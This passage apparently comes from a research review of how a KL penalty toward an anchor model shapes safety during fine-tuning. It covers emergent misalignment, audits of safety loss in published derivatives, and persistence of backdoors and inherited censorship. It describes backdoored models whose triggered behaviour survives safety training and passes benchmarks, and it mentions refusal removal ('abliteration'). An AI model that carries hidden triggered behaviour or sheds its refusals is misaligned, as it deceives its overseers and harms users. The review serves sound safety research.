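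$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(1-\rho)\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(y)\big] = -\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(y) = \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

This is the gradient of the forward KL, even though the developer's log shows the reverse KL. In theory, the forward KL should protect the anchor's behaviours better, but training estimates the gradient from tokens that the new model writes. Once the model has almost stopped opening its answers with a refusal, the tokens that begin a refusal rarely appear in the sample.

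*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with β = 0.1 and compared several versions of the penalty. Versions with a correct gradient for the reverse KL did better than the one described above, on mathematics and on other tasks. A developer who wants to know what an earlier stage preserved would therefore need to know β, the estimator, and where the estimator entered training.

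A strong penalty can also make safety training less effective. *Safety Instincts* (2025) rewarded models for confident answers, since they tended to be more confident when refusing harmful requests. The trained model resisted 98.3% of attacks with β = 0.005 but only 93.6% with β = 0.01, because the stronger penalty kept it closer to a less safe anchor.

### Training on harmful examples

Training on mathematics problems is unlikely to make a model less safe, so harmful training data is a more demanding test. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday question. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

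Emergent misalignment differs from an ordinary loss of refusals, which makes a model more willing to help with harmful requests. An emergently misaligned model can also give harmful answers to innocent questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the two as related but distinct, and notes that researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) tested whether a KL penalty prevents emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples of insecure code, or on the same number of examples of subtly bad legal, medical or security advice. They ran SFT with and without the penalty, a controlled comparison that Cho's study lacks. The penalty was towards the original model, and they calculated it on the same harmful examples.

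The team then asked each model eight open-ended questions unrelated to the training topic, each in three formats, and collected multiple answers. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The team also asked 30 held-out questions on the training topic to see whether the model had learned to give the bad advice.

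| Fine-tuning | Legal data: general questions | Legal data: legal questions | Medical data: general questions | Medical data: medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Harmful examples only | 25.3% | 22.7% | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| With KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 2.2% | 8.7% | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| With 5% random benign examples | 2.3% | 21.2% | 4.4% | 52.0% |
| With 5% selected benign examples | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.5% | 52.4% |

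The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the general misalignment on both datasets, even though it measured divergence only on legal or medical examples, not on the general questions. In this case, limiting drift on the training prompts also limited it elsewhere, which the formulas alone do not guarantee.

The penalty also kept the model from fully learning the narrow behaviour. Bad legal advice fell by about 60% and bad medical advice by about 30%. Kaczér and colleagues treat this as a drawback, because they use the narrow behaviour as a stand-in for whatever a customer wants the model to learn. A developer who had included bad advice by accident would want this reduction.

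The results depended heavily on β. On the legal data, a β of 0.01 left general misalignment at 23.5%, barely below the 25.3% without a penalty. At 0.3, general misalignment almost disappeared, but so did the narrow behaviour. The useful range of β also differed between datasets. On insecure code, a β of 0.03 removed most of the general misalignment and left the narrow behaviour almost unchanged, but on the legal data it only reduced general misalignment to 18.4%. These values do not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, where β weights the penalty against a reward instead of the SFT loss.

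Results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct were similar. On legal data, the penalty reduced general misalignment from 40.8% to 5.8%, and on medical data from 35.4% to 2.5%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods may be noise.

A penalty on the network's internal activations had almost no effect at any strength the team tried. This fits Shenfeld's finding that changes in activations are a poor predictor of forgetting, although Shenfeld measured skills rather than misalignment.

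### Mixing in good examples instead

The last two rows of the table show the main alternative, which Kaczér's team calls interleaving. The team mixed ordinary helpful answers from WildGuardMix, a public dataset, into the harmful training data. Randomly chosen answers worked about as well as the KL penalty on the legal data and less well on the medical data.

The team improved on this by selecting the examples most likely to counteract misalignment. They took several models that they had deliberately misaligned with other datasets, and measured how badly each one predicted a candidate answer. They then compared this with the aligned model's prediction:

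$$s = \frac{\bar L_{\mathrm{misaligned}} - L_{\mathrm{aligned}}}{L_{\mathrm{aligned}} + \varepsilon}$$

Here $L$ is the average loss per token on the answer, $\bar L$ is that loss averaged over the misaligned models, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating the ranking. A high score means a misaligned model would be much less likely than the aligned one to write the answer. Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals, and training on them made the model less coherent on general questions, so the team filtered them out.

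The selected examples reduced general misalignment in the smaller model slightly more than the penalty did, and they did not interfere with the narrow task. However, they preserved coherence less well than the penalty. After training on legal data, 15% of the model's answers to general questions were incoherent with the selected examples, compared with 2% under the KL penalty and 23% with no defence.

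Kaczér and colleagues conclude that interleaving selected examples is the best method overall. The results from their larger model support this less clearly. With 5% extra data, the KL penalty left less general misalignment than interleaving selected examples on three of the four datasets. With four times as much benign data, interleaving did better on every dataset except insecure code, and general misalignment was at most 1.3%.

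In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples seemed to undo emergent misalignment almost at once, but most of this effect came from differences in answer length between the aligned and misaligned data. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could switch back and forth between the two states repeatedly. Some of the benefit of interleaving in Kaczér's experiments could have a similar cause, because the benign examples came from a different source than the harmful ones.

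### When the penalty blocks the new task

Kaczér's team also tested whether the defences interfere with harmless tasks. They wrote algebra exercises with redefined operators, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary SFT reached 30% to 38%, and SFT with interleaving did about as well. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1, the model scored no more than 1%, the same as before training. It did well on the version that kept the usual meanings.

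The anchor gives a redefined answer such as "2 + 3 = 6" very little probability, so the penalty for learning it is high. But this alone doesn't seem to explain such a complete failure. Suppose the anchor gives the required token a probability of one in a million, and the loss and the penalty both apply per token. With β = 0.1, a model at the best trade-off between them would still produce that token about two thirds of the time. How training proceeds or how the software scales the penalty may also have contributed.

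The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a more realistic task that was also new to the model. The original model scored 0%, ordinary SFT reached 42%, and SFT with the penalty reached 45%. Redefined arithmetic contradicts what the anchor learned, whereas Faroese mostly adds to it, which may be why training with the penalty failed on the arithmetic but not on Faroese. In a reinforcement learning test on school mathematics, a smaller model rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with β = 0.1, but fell to 61% with β = 1.

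*How to train your model organism* (2026) found little benefit from adding a similar penalty, reverse KL with β = 0.1, to SFT. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give an unwanted behaviour to study it, in this case a bias that appears only after a trigger. The penalty did not measurably improve how well the models kept their other abilities or how natural they seemed. If anything, it helped the bias take hold. For age bias, 3 of 12 runs succeeded with the penalty and 1 of 12 without it. For race bias, 3 of 6 succeeded with it and 1 of 6 without it. These numbers are too small to establish an effect, but they are a reason not to assume that the penalty blocks unwanted behaviour in general.

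### The assumption about the original model

When describing their penalty, Kaczér and colleagues "presume" the original model to be aligned. This was reasonable for their experiments because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave misaligned answers to only about 0.1% of the general questions before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave harmful answers to 63% of the BeaverTails prompts, so if it had been the anchor, the same penalty would have pulled the model towards those answers. Choosing interleaved examples by their score also requires an aligned model for comparison, though choosing benign examples at random does not.

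An anchor's earlier training may also affect how it responds to harmful data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activations on the evaluation questions before any narrow fine-tuning, and used them to predict how aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Activations from the pretrained model were as predictive as those from the chat model, so some of the vulnerability may already be present before post-training.

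The protection may not last once the penalty is removed. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) suppressed emergent misalignment with a KL penalty, but that the misalignment spread after a little further training without it. Soligo's team argues that this happens because a model can become harmful in general with a smaller change to its weights than it needs to become harmful on only one topic, and the result is more stable.

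A model that has learned to give bad legal advice under a KL penalty could therefore look almost as safe as its anchor on general questions, then become broadly misaligned when the next developer continues training without the penalty. Safety losses are common in public fine-tunes, even when their developers had no harmful aim. A developer who downloads a model trained under a penalty would need to know that its training included harmful examples and that the penalty had contained their effect, but a model card that names only the parent model would include neither fact.

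## How much safety do fine-tuned models lose, and does earlier safety training matter?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when none of the new data is harmful. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets of everyday instructions with answers. Both models then gave more harmful answers on average, as Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues recount in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the same effect in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B after training on school mathematics, sentiment classification or code, and a larger effect when the data also contained harmful examples.

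In these experiments, the researchers chose the fine-tuning data. Someone who downloads a derivative to use as an anchor usually has no control over that data, so they need to know how much safety published derivatives have lost.

### An audit of published derivatives

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested models that other people had fine-tuned and uploaded to Hugging Face. From models with 1 to 2 billion parameters released since September 2024, they took the four with the most fine-tunes and collected 2,688 of their derivatives. They used a keyword search to keep the 1,298 whose model cards used terms related to fine-tuning or safety, then used a language model to check those cards for four facts. It found the task on 1,067 cards and the training method on 1,060, but the dataset on only 362 and any safety aim or measure on only 147, with all four on just 65.

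Han and Takahashi hand-picked a varied set of models from those with better-documented model cards. The results therefore don't estimate the average safety loss across Hugging Face, where most derivatives have poorer documentation. The main comparison covers eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B, each scored against the official chat model of its family.

The audit used 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts, grouped into four axes:

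- Safety covers harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) and instructions hidden in other text.
- Cyber covers help with hacking and dangerous code.
- Excess covers refusals of harmless prompts that merely look harmful.
- General covers knowledge and reasoning.

Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better on every axis. The scores come from about 40% of the prompts, because Han and Takahashi used the rest to build a safety patch, the main subject of their paper. On the safety axis, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 55.8 and the eight other Llama models averaged 50.9, a loss of 4.9 points.

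| Llama model | Training | Safety note on the card | Change in safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vikhr-Instruct | Step-by-step reasoning | None | +6.2 |
| APIGen-FC | Calling software tools | Documented safety | −1.1 |
| Abliterated | Removal of refusals | Refusals removed | −1.9 |
| CyberXP Agent | Assessing cyber threats | Human oversight | −2.0 |
| code-instruct | Coding | None | −3.1 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software tools | None | −5.7 |
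| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation and content safety | Content safety | −14.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Pretraining only | Meta's default safety | −17.5 |

The last row is the pretrained model from which Meta made the chat model. Han and Takahashi included it partly to see whether their patch would help it. Its low score therefore shows how much safety Meta's post-training added and doesn't measure any loss from fine-tuning.

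The same problem probably affects two other rows. The card for *Llama 3.2 1B Aegis SFT DPO* lists the pretrained model as its parent, so the apparent 14-point loss is measured against a model Aegis didn't start from. Compared with its actual parent, Aegis is about 3 points safer. The weights suggest code-instruct has the same parent. In the layer Han and Takahashi measured, Aegis, code-instruct and the pretrained model all differ from the chat model by 18.3%, while the other five models differ by at most 3.8%. Leaving out these three models reduces the average loss from 4.9 points to 0.9.

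That average still includes Abliterated, which lost only 1.9 points even though its maker deliberately removed its refusals. The removal may have worked poorly on such a small model. Another possible reason is that Han and Takahashi gave every model the same system prompt, a standing instruction that told it to refuse unsafe requests. The scores may therefore understate how harmful a derivative would be without that prompt. An "uncensored" derivative of Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.8 points higher on safety than the original, which suggests the test often misses a loss of refusals.

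The Qwen derivatives scored 0.7 points higher on safety than Qwen3-1.7B on average, but only because one model, trained with RLVR to call software tools, gained 18.5 points. Its acceptance of harmless prompts also fell by 30 points, so much of its apparent safety gain may come from refusing more requests of every kind. The other three derivatives lost 5.2 points on average, mostly because a coding model called Sushi-Coder lost 13.5.

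Larger models were not consistently better or worse. Four derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B gained 1.4 points on average, and four of Qwen3.5-27B lost 2.3. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, one trained to detect unsafe content gained 11.9 points and another trained on programming puzzles lost 13.3.

The safety notes on the model cards were a poor guide to these results. Vikhr-Instruct had no note, yet it was the only Llama model in the table to improve.

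The audit's labels are also noisy. Three language models labeled each answer by majority vote. On answers from the patched models, they were unanimous only 22.4% of the time across all benchmarks. Most of the judging tasks had two possible labels, and three judges choosing between two labels at random would be unanimous 25% of the time. A fourth model agreed with the majority on 79% of a sample from HarmBench, one of the safety benchmarks, so some of the labels are better than the overall figure suggests. Han and Takahashi treat the exact point differences as showing only direction.

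The differences between derivatives are more informative than the averages. Models from the same family ranged from 6 points safer to 17 points less safe in one case, and from 18 points safer to 13 points less safe in another, so the parent's name is a weak predictor of a derivative's safety.

### Similar refusals from different safety data

The audit compares models that differ in many ways at once, so it can't isolate the effect of an anchor's safety history. A better experiment would take models that refuse equally often but learned to refuse from different data, fine-tune them in the same way, and compare the results.

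Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, came close to this. They had to train their own chat models because the developers of most released ones have not published their safety training. They applied SFT to the pretrained Llama-2-7B, using 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with safety examples. The safety examples paired 7,774 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails collection with Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses, which were typically refusals.

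The models differed in which safety examples they learned from. Hsiung's team ran every safety example and the dataset they planned to use for later fine-tuning through a model that had no safety training, and recorded its internal state at the last token of each example. They ranked the safety examples by their average cosine similarity to the fine-tuning dataset. Cosine similarity measures how closely two internal states point in the same direction. One model learned from the 5,000 most similar examples, one from the 5,000 least similar and one from a random 5,000.

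The team then fine-tuned each model on harmless data and tested it on harmful prompts from the HEx-PHI benchmark. The table gives the harmfulness rates. SAMSum is a dataset of chat conversations with summaries.

| Safety examples in the earlier training | Before fine-tuning | After Alpaca | After Alpaca with 3% safety examples | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 55.3% | 31.7% | 55.7% |
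| 5,000 most similar | 7.0% | 44.7% | 27.7% | 39.0% |
| 5,000 random | 6.7% | 41.3% | 23.0% | 36.7% |
| 5,000 least similar | 6.7% | 39.7% | 17.3% | 35.7% |
| All 7,774 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 21.7% | 29.7% |

The high-similarity and low-similarity models were only 0.3 points apart before fine-tuning, so a developer who tested both then would have had no reason to prefer either one. The gap was 5 points after fine-tuning on Alpaca and 10 points after fine-tuning on Alpaca mixed with new safety examples.

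The 5-point gap could be chance. The reported rates are consistent with a test of about 300 prompts, which would give the gap a standard error of about 4 points, and Hsiung and colleagues report no repeated training runs. The consistency of the results is stronger evidence. The team repeated the experiment with Llama-2-13B and two Gemma 2 models, and with smaller sets of 1,000 safety examples. This gives 16 comparisons between high and low similarity for fine-tuning on harmless data without a defence, and the high-similarity model ended up more harmful in all of them.

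Some of those comparisons are less well controlled than the one in the table. With 5,000 safety examples, the high-similarity models based on Llama-2-13B and Gemma were already 5 to 9 points more harmful before fine-tuning. Only the Llama-2-7B models started at equal rates, but those rates are averages over models built for four different fine-tuning datasets, so the exact starting point of each pair is unknown.

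The two sets of 5,000 examples also share 2,226 examples, because both come from the same 7,774, so the two histories differ less than their labels suggest. The sets of 1,000 don't overlap, but the gap after Alpaca was no larger with them, at 3 points.

The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the model trained on all the safety examples had a harmfulness rate of 32.3%, compared with 55.3% for the model trained on none. The gap between them had shrunk from 60 points to 23, so training on harmless instructions removed more than half of the benefit of the safety data. It also made the model without safety data slightly less harmful, so this fine-tuning can help an anchor with no safety training, although it hurts one with good safety training.

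### Why similar data might erase refusals

Hsiung and colleagues explain the effect of similarity as a kind of overfitting. If all the safety examples lie close together in the model's internal representation, the model learns to refuse on only a narrow range of inputs. Later training on data in that range has its largest effect on the parts of the model that its refusals depend on. Refusals learned from safety examples far from the new data are less affected.

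An earlier experiment by the same team supports this explanation, but only indirectly. They sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters by internal representation and picked 100 questions from a cluster that asked for lists, such as tips for staying healthy. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on these questions damaged its safety more than fine-tuning it on 100 Alpaca examples that other researchers' method had selected because they resembled harmful data. The list questions were harmless but very similar to each other, whereas the explanation concerns similarity between the new dataset and the old safety data.

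The results with openly harmful data don't fit this explanation. When Hsiung's team fine-tuned the Llama-2-7B models on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, the high-similarity model reached a harmfulness rate of 67.0% and the low-similarity model 69.7%, the reverse of the predicted order. The gap is small enough to be chance, but in that case similarity had no visible effect. On the same data, one of the Gemma models ended at 85% to 89% when its earlier training included 5,000 safety examples and at 49% to 54% when it included only 1,000, although more safety data should have helped.

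A plausible reading is that similarity matters when refusals erode as a side effect but hardly matters when the new data directly teaches the model to comply. Even the full set of safety data gave little protection against the harmful examples. The model trained on it reached 64.0%, compared with 75.3% for the one with no safety data.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other explanations for the damage from harmless data that do not involve similarity. Safety training may mostly change the first few tokens of an answer, or it may depend on a small share of the weights. A model may also tend to return to its pretrained behaviour because it saw so much more data in pretraining. If they are right, almost any later training could weaken refusals, whichever safety examples the anchor learned from. These explanations are compatible with Hsiung's results, since similarity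 could make a general weakness worse.

To use Hsiung's finding to choose an anchor, a developer needs the anchor's safety data, or at least a similarity score from someone who has that data. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that companies offering fine-tuning could compute the similarity for each customer's dataset and pick the model least at risk. They also advise keeping safety data private, because an attacker who had it could design a harmless-looking dataset to resemble it. If that advice were followed, a developer who downloaded an anchor couldn't compute the similarity themselves.

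### Why safety measurements disagree

Gaps of 5 or 10 points are hard to interpret without knowing how much results vary when the experiment is repeated. To measure this, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on an equally large part of Alpaca, with five random seeds for each combination, and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs (passes through the data). A further experiment, described below, brought the total to 150 checkpoints. They tested the models on 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench and counted how many each model fulfilled.

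Fine-tuning made every model substantially more harmful, whichever dataset was used, so the basic finding from 2023 held up. But the size of the increase varied: after four epochs on Dolly, Llama's harmfulness rate ranged from 73% to 82% depending only on the random seed. If a study trains one model per method and finds a 9-point difference, the methods may therefore be equally safe. The 10-point gap between Hsiung's Llama-2-7B models fine-tuned on Alpaca with added safety examples is about this size, although the models and benchmark were different.

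The results also depend on temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harmfulness rate of the Llama models but made no clear difference for Mistral. At 0.7, one Llama model refused a request for a racist insult in one run and fulfilled it in another.

Fraser's team also asked whether the damage comes from the new data or from fine-tuning itself. They had Llama answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions and then trained it on its own answers. Llama trained this way was far less harmful than the models trained on the original answers, and with the Dolly questions it was at first slightly safer than before fine-tuning. This agrees with Shenfeld's finding that a model forgets less when it learns from answers it was already likely to give.

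It isn't certain which checkpoints Fraser and colleagues started from. They describe both models as instruction-tuned, but they link to repositories without "Instruct" in the name, which normally hold the pretrained versions. If they started from those versions, the models had little safety training to lose, and the rise in harmfulness came mostly from learning to follow instructions.

In a later paper, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues from the same group argue that safety studies often fine-tune with arbitrary settings that no developer would choose. They fine-tuned four chat models with several settings and, for each task, compared the original model with its most accurate fine-tuned checkpoint. They tested safety with 1,840 harmful prompts from four benchmarks and used Llama Guard 3, a model trained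 to detect unsafe text, to judge the responses.

| Fine-tuned on | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original chat model) | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science10k (science with reasoning) | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| ARC (multiple-choice science) | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| BoolQ (true-or-false questions) | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

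Most of the changes are small, and in 5 of the 16 cases the fine-tuned model had a lower harmfulness rate than the original. The two largest increases probably reflect a lost ability to answer in sentences, not a loss of safety. ARC trains a model to reply with a single letter, and the Qwen models often did the same with harmful prompts. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the coherence of answers alongside any safety score.

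The choice of benchmark can reverse the conclusion too. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original chat model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of clearly harmful prompts from BeaverTails. The choice of judge can have the same effect. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained on Alpaca, its harmfulness rate fell between the first and fifth epochs according to Llama Guard, but rose overall according to a judge that counted every fulfilled request. The two judges measure different things, because a model can fulfil a request harmlessly.

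The two studies also found different effects from longer training. In Fraser's experiments, harmfulness either kept rising after the first epoch or stayed high, while in Vishnubhotla's it usually rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell. The studies used different models, datasets and judges, and nobody has yet explained the later fall.

*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves that a model can keep its average loss of safety within a set limit while becoming less safe on a sizeable share of prompts. For example, a fine-tuned model that refuses 50 harmful requests its parent answered, and answers 50 others its parent refused, has the same harmfulness rate as its parent. To see the difference, a developer has to compare the two models prompt by prompt, which requires access to the parent.

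### History and β together

Almost all of these experiments used SFT without a KL penalty. Three derivatives in the audit used DPO, GRPO or RLVR, which can anchor a model to its starting point, but Han and Takahashi list no KL coefficients. The losses therefore show what can happen to a model's safety training without such an anchor, but not how much of the loss a penalty would have prevented.

No published experiment appears to vary both the anchor's safety history and β. Hsiung's team varied the history but used no penalty. Kaczér's team varied β, but always with a well-aligned original model. Cho's team trained from anchors with very different harmfulness rates but did not vary β for any of them. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) penalizes KL divergence from a "well-aligned reference model" on a small set of safety examples and varies the weight of this safety term from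 0.5 to 100. It does not appear to compare references with different safety histories.

Hsiung's models would suit this experiment. Each could serve as its own anchor while being fine-tuned on Alpaca with several values of β and several seeds. If the penalty protects refusals mainly by limiting how far the weights move, a large enough β should keep the high-similarity and low-similarity models near their starting harmfulness rate of about 7%, and the choice of safety data would hardly matter. If it mainly protects answers to prompts like those in Alpaca, the gap between the two models could remain. The model without safety data would be a useful comparison because fine-tuning on Alpaca alone reduced its harmfulness rate from 63% to 55%, and a strong penalty might prevent that improvement.

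## Which unwanted traits of the anchor survive?

A KL penalty strong enough to preserve an anchor's refusals also preserves its faults, unless the new reward opposes them. Some faults show up in ordinary preference data, where the anchor ranks a worse answer above a better one, but others appear only on prompts the developer never thinks to try.

### When the anchor prefers the worse answer

DPO training can nearly stop on a pair while the model still prefers the worse answer. For example, suppose β = 1 and the anchor's log-odds for the better answer are −5, so it gives the worse answer about 148 times as often as the better one. If training raises the log-odds to −2, the model still prefers the worse answer by about 7 to 1. However, the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the model's log-odds and the anchor's, which is now 3, so the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.05. The size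 of the updates is proportional to σ(−3), or about 0.05, compared with 0.5 at the start.

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this premature satisfaction. A smaller β delays it. At β = 0.1, the log-odds have to move by 30 before the updates shrink this much. But log-odds add up over hundreds of tokens, so they can start far below zero for real pairs. Yang and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 47 in the log-odds for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

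In the same measurement, the anchor gave the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one in nearly half of the pairs. For 45.5% of them, the gap was large enough that even the exact RLHF optimum at β = 0.1 would do the same. Yuan's team found a similar share, about 45%, for an anchor that had already been through preference training. Length probably explains part of this. A long answer has a lower total probability than a short one, whatever its quality, so an anchor can give a worse answer a higher probability because it is shorter.

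Yuan's team proposes HyPO, a one-line fix that treats the anchor as neutral whenever it prefers the worse answer. In the example, the −5 becomes 0 and the update weight rises from 0.05 to 0.88. When this was the only change to DPO, the share of evaluation pairs that the model's own probabilities ordered correctly rose from 55.9% to 60.4%. The paper's headline figure, an average relative improvement of 41% over DPO, comes partly from a better anchor and an extra margin. On Llama 3 models, about half of the gain remained without those two additions.

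Yang's team instead requires the new model to improve on the anchor by an additional margin, a method they call constrained preference optimization (CPO). To test it with bad anchors, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to imitate the rejected answers from part of a preference dataset. They then used this model as both the starting point and the anchor for training on the rest of the dataset. The last two columns of the table show win rates against a fixed opponent, adjusted for answer length.

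| Data used to corrupt the anchor | Pairs where the anchor prefers the worse answer | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 57% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

CPO reached 34.0% with the uncorrupted anchor and the same judge, so it made up for only part of the damage. Some of the remaining loss may come from starting with worse weights and having less clean data. Yang's team also tried treating the uncorrupted anchor as neutral on such pairs, much as HyPO does, and this scored 23.9%, ten points below CPO.

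Both remedies give the new labels priority over the anchor. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that if a label is wrong and the anchor is right, HyPO may amplify the error. If a careless judge prefers a harmful answer to a refusal, for example, a well-trained anchor will assign the refusal a higher probability. HyPO will then ignore the anchor on a pair where its safety training was useful.

### Good answers the anchor has almost lost

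An anchor can also lack desirable behaviours that earlier training removed. Cha and Cho argue that distilled models make poor anchors because distillation tends to drop rare behaviours. A new model trained from such an anchor seldom produces those behaviours, so training has few chances to reward the desirable ones. Even when one does appear, the KL penalty for making it common is high.

The first test used a toy problem in which the data formed eight clusters and the reward favoured one of them. A larger model covered six clusters, and a model distilled from it covered three or four. Across 20 random seeds, aligning the larger model and then distilling it gave higher rewards and steadier results than distilling first. More training did not eliminate the difference.

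They then repeated the comparison with small language models from the SmolLM2 family. Aligning a 360-million-parameter model before distilling it again gave higher rewards than aligning a distilled 135-million-parameter model directly. This is weaker evidence for the claim about rare behaviours, because the two anchors differed in size and the reward favoured text with high probability under a third model, which was mostly common text. The concern still applies to anchors like Kimi K3, whose last training stage was distillation, because a developer who has only the final model can't tell which behaviours that stage removed.

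### Behaviour that needs a trigger

A hidden behaviour may appear only when the prompt contains a rare trigger. If no training prompt contains the trigger, the behaviour never occurs during training, so the reward can't discourage it and the KL penalty doesn't measure it. The behaviour changes only if updates made for other prompts alter the weights it depends on, and the penalty tends to limit those updates.

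Even a developer who finds the trigger has to overcome the penalty. Suppose the anchor misbehaves 99% of the time when it sees the trigger, and the developer trains on prompts that contain it, with a reward that favours good behaviour by 0.3. At β = 0.1, the optimal model still misbehaves on 83% of these prompts. Raising the reward gap to 1 reduces that rate to 0.4%.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), the best-known experiment on persistence, trained language models to write vulnerable code when a trigger was present, then gave them safety training. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), the behaviour remained active after reinforcement learning with rewards for being helpful, honest and harmless. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that some such behaviours also survived SFT and adversarial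 training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. Adversarial training may have taught the models to recognize their triggers better.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) extends this to pretraining. A behaviour planted at that stage survived SFT, DPO and RLVR on clean data in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, though a second way of planting it worked much less well. The affected models never showed the behaviour on a set of ordinary command-line requests, and they matched a clean model on standard benchmarks. A developer running those tests would have seen nothing wrong, although other methods are designed to look for hidden behaviour.

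*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* found that later fine-tuning erased some of a wide range of hidden behaviours, weakened others and left others in place. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that methods designed to prevent forgetting also help hidden behaviour persist. A KL penalty is also meant to prevent forgetting, so it could well help hidden behaviour persist too.

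A behaviour can depend on an unusual prompt even if nobody planted it. Hirundo, a company that publishes modified models, reported in October 2026 that the security of code written by Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder changes with the client named in the developer's instructions (*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, 2026). No independent replication had appeared by 1 November. If the result holds, fine-tuning on coding tasks that name no client would neither reveal nor correct the difference.

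### Inherited political censorship

Censorship in Chinese open-weight models is better documented, and it is triggered by topic. A developer who fine-tunes a model for coding or finance has little reason to include questions about Tiananmen Square, so the anchor's behavior on those questions is likely to survive.

Many models could be affected. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) puts the number of Qwen derivatives at more than 100,000. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF), reports that 39% of the fine-tuned models created on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025 were based on Qwen models.

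But a Chinese parent model is not always heavily censored. *R1dacted* (2025) gave QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, 10,030 prompts used to study censorship in DeepSeek's R1. QwQ clearly refused only 13, most of them about the events of 4 June 1989. This count leaves out evasive answers, which *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) calls soft censorship. More recently, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported that Qwen avoids discussing Tiananmen Square and Winnie the Pooh, a nickname that critics use for Xi Jinping.

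A slanted answer also doesn't prove that a model has a Chinese parent. *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, leaned further towards Beijing's positions when researchers questioned them in Chinese rather than English. Pretraining on Chinese text could produce this difference by itself. To show that a derivative inherited its censorship, a researcher would need to compare it with its parent on the same questions in the same language.

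A model can also pick up censorship by training on another model's answers rather than starting from its weights, though the evidence is mixed. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites research in which R1's censorship persisted across languages and carried over to models distilled from it. Staunstrup (2026), in *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI*, describes research showing that a model trained only on a Chinese model's answers can end up avoiding some of the same topics. By contrast, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, a post by the lab that ran the experiment, reports no such transfer to OpenAI's open-weight model. The lab trained the model on short passages following a mistake in its reasoning, so political topics may rarely have come up. The lab had not yet tested a student model derived from a Chinese one.

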